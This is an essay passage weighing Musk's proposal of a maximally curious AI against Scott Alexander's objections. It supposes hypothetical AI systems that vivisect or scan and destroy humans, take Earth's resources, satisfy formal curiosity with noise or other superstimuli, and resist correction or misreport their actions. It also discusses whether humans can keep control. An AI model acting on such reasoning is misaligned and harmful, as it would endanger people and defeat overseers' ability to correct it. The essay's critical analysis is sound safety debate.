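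Unlike many fixed external goals, curiosity could give a machine a reason to find out how people behave under torture. A machine built to keep a warehouse stocked might take land or electricity that people need, but it would have no use for that knowledge. Alexander suspects that the motives closest to the good kind of curiosity are unusually bad ones to end up with by accident, and gives vivisection as his example.

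### How long the interest would last

Even a machine that studied happy people would eventually know a lot about them. Alexander recalls that scientists have occasionally built colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown. After a thousand years of human flourishing, he writes, the machine might find a race of intelligent lizard-people more interesting.

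Schmidhuber agrees that the interest would fade, and a remark by Musk suggests the same. Musk told Patel that the world may be a simulation, and that whoever runs it would keep only the interesting versions going. People do this with their own simulations, he said: "We terminate the boring simulation." If a curious AI did the same, humans would be safe only as long as it found them interesting.

Musk's best reply is that humanity keeps changing, so nobody can finish learning about it. Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 bits a machine doesn't know about people, and that each day it studies them, it learns a tenth of what it doesn't yet know. Meanwhile, people do new things that add 10 bits a day. The machine learns 100 bits on the first day, but if it kept studying only people, its daily gain would fall towards 10 bits and level off there.

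Suppose the machine could instead learn 50 bits on any day by studying other AIs. From the ninth day, that is the better choice. But while the machine ignores people, the unknown facts about them accumulate, and once these exceed 500 bits, studying people is again the better choice. In the long run, the machine studies people about one day in five. AIs could therefore turn mainly to each other, as Schmidhuber predicts, and still keep some interest in people, provided that people keep producing something new to learn.

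Even if people are valuable to the machine, it might not let them live, because keeping them uses resources. In the example, people are worth 10 bits a day to it in the long run. It would keep them only if the resources they use could not produce more knowledge in some other way.

By Schmidhuber's figure, space has a billion times more sunlight than Earth. If a machine's learning is proportional to its energy, taking Earth's share would raise its learning by a billionth. A machine that learned 5 billion bits a day in space would gain 5 bits a day by taking Earth's sunlight but lose the 10 that people supply, so it would leave them alone. This is Musk's point about the tiny number of extra robots. But a better machine that learned 20 billion bits a day would gain 20 bits, so it would learn more by taking the sunlight than by keeping people.

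Human novelty thus protects people only if the machine has no better source of discoveries. An agent rewarded for compression progress might have a far better source within reach, because the encryption box would, according to the 2025 supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, supply easy discoveries much faster than people could.

### Learning from copies instead of people

A machine might also want to learn about people without wanting to keep them. Alexander suggests that it could dissect a few thousand humans, work out the basic principles, and then simulate people in whatever situations it liked. If detailed simulations took too much computing power, it could use crude ones, like the citizens in the game SimCity, who have little more than preferences about traffic. He does not know whether the detailed simulations would be conscious, and thinks the machine would not care.

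He thinks the machine would most likely scan everyone, vaporise the originals because they were inconvenient, learn the general principles of intelligent life from the scans, and then lose interest in the subject. It would then take the Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator.

For a curious AI, an intact civilisation has some advantages over a simulation of one. A simulation contains only what its builder knew and what follows from that knowledge, so a machine that has misunderstood people would need to compare its predictions with how real people behave to find out. Destroying people is also irreversible, so a machine that expects to have better questions in a hundred years has reason to keep the only population that could answer them.

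These are good reasons not to destroy humanity early. They would not protect the few thousand people being dissected, because losing those people would hardly alter the civilisation under study. These reasons also weaken as the machine's models improve. Simulations have an advantage over the real world, which has only one history. To learn why a war broke out, a machine could simulate the preceding years ten thousand times with small changes, which it cannot do with living people.

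Scans also weaken Musk's reply to Patel. Eliminating humanity would lose the information associated with it only if the machine had not recorded that information first. The machine could not record what people would have done in the future, and the value of that information depends on how well the machine can predict it.

### Whether training would produce the right curiosity

All these arguments assume that designers can make a machine curious in the sense Musk has in mind, and Alexander doubts it. Suppose that trainers reward an AI whenever it does something that seems curious and punish it when it seems incurious. It learns to explore the jungles of Guatemala for lost cities and to send probes to the moons of Neptune, and it passes every test. Many different motives would have produced the same behaviour:

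- The machine might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could destroy the solar system, because nothing is easier to know completely than empty space.
- It might be curious only about things that already exist. It could then forbid people to have children, who would make the world more complicated without satisfying any curiosity it has.
- It might measure interest by complexity in the mathematical sense. Random noise is more complex than people, so it could replace them with noise.

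The last motive is a version of the noise trap. Alexander expects most formal definitions of curiosity to have a "superstimulus" like this, something people would find very boring but that scores higher than anything they care about.

Designers could avoid the trainers' guesswork by computing information gain or compression progress directly. But Musk's argument depends on the machine finding people more interesting than rocks, which these formulas do not guarantee. Some learners would gain information by recording the position of every stone on Mars, even though a human visitor might find the planet dull.

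Human curiosity ranks facts very differently. Most people would rather hear what a neighbour did last night than count pebbles, because they care about neighbours. To give a machine the same preference, designers would need something like the weights Looks proposed, and those weights are just as hard to get right here.

It is also unclear which features of people would interest the machine. In a deliberately absurd example, Alexander imagines that fingerprints turn out to be the most complex and unpredictable thing about humans, while their food culture follows from a few taste receptors. The machine might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone nutrient sludge. Musk's reasoning that humanity is interesting has a gap, because it doesn't establish which parts of human life a machine would preserve.

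Alexander concedes that nobody knows how to install a chosen goal reliably, so the problem is not unique to xAI. But he thinks curiosity makes it harder in practice. Developers can test obedience every day by giving a model office work, and correct what goes wrong before they build anything more powerful. They have fewer everyday tasks on which to test a drive to explore. Many researchers also hope to ask a slightly superhuman AI to work out how to make later ones safe, but a curious AI might prefer to study something else, such as insects.

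### Giving orders and changing one's mind

Alexander's last argument is that if Musk builds curiosity in as the final goal, he can't take it back if it proves to be a mistake. If he instead builds a machine that follows his orders, he can order it to be as curious as possible and tell it to stop if it starts vivisecting people. For now, Alexander would concentrate on getting AIs to follow orders at all and leave the choice of a grand purpose for later.

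The argument applies equally to most fixed external goals, since a paperclip maximiser has as much reason as a learner to resist correction. The order-following machine is safer because people can still change what it does, and it loses this advantage if it learns to resist them or to misreport what it is doing.

Musk has two possible answers. One is to adapt his question about morality and ask whose orders the machine would follow, since an obedient superintelligence gives enormous power to whoever commands it. Alexander hopes for a world with many AIs that obey many different people, in which governments can still defend themselves and enforce their laws. That balance might not hold, so the question is serious. But raising it doesn't show that a curious machine would treat people well, or answer the objections about experiments, boredom and simulation.

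Alexander also observes that by choosing curiosity, Musk would still be choosing the machine's values, only indirectly. There are other ways to avoid fixing one group's present opinions forever. For example, Alexander imagines telling a machine to be moral in the sense that human literature gives the word, as people would understand it if they were wiser and more honest with themselves. He would not start with this either, because the first attempt would probably go wrong, but the instruction at least refers to people's good.

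Musk's other answer is that control will not last. He told Patel that if there is a million times more artificial than biological intelligence, it would be foolish to assume that people can keep control of it, and all they can do is try to give it the right values. If he is right, Alexander's machine that takes orders is only a temporary arrangement. But during that time, people could find out whether a machine's curiosity is the kind they wanted, and if the machine accepts correction, they have more than one attempt to get it right.
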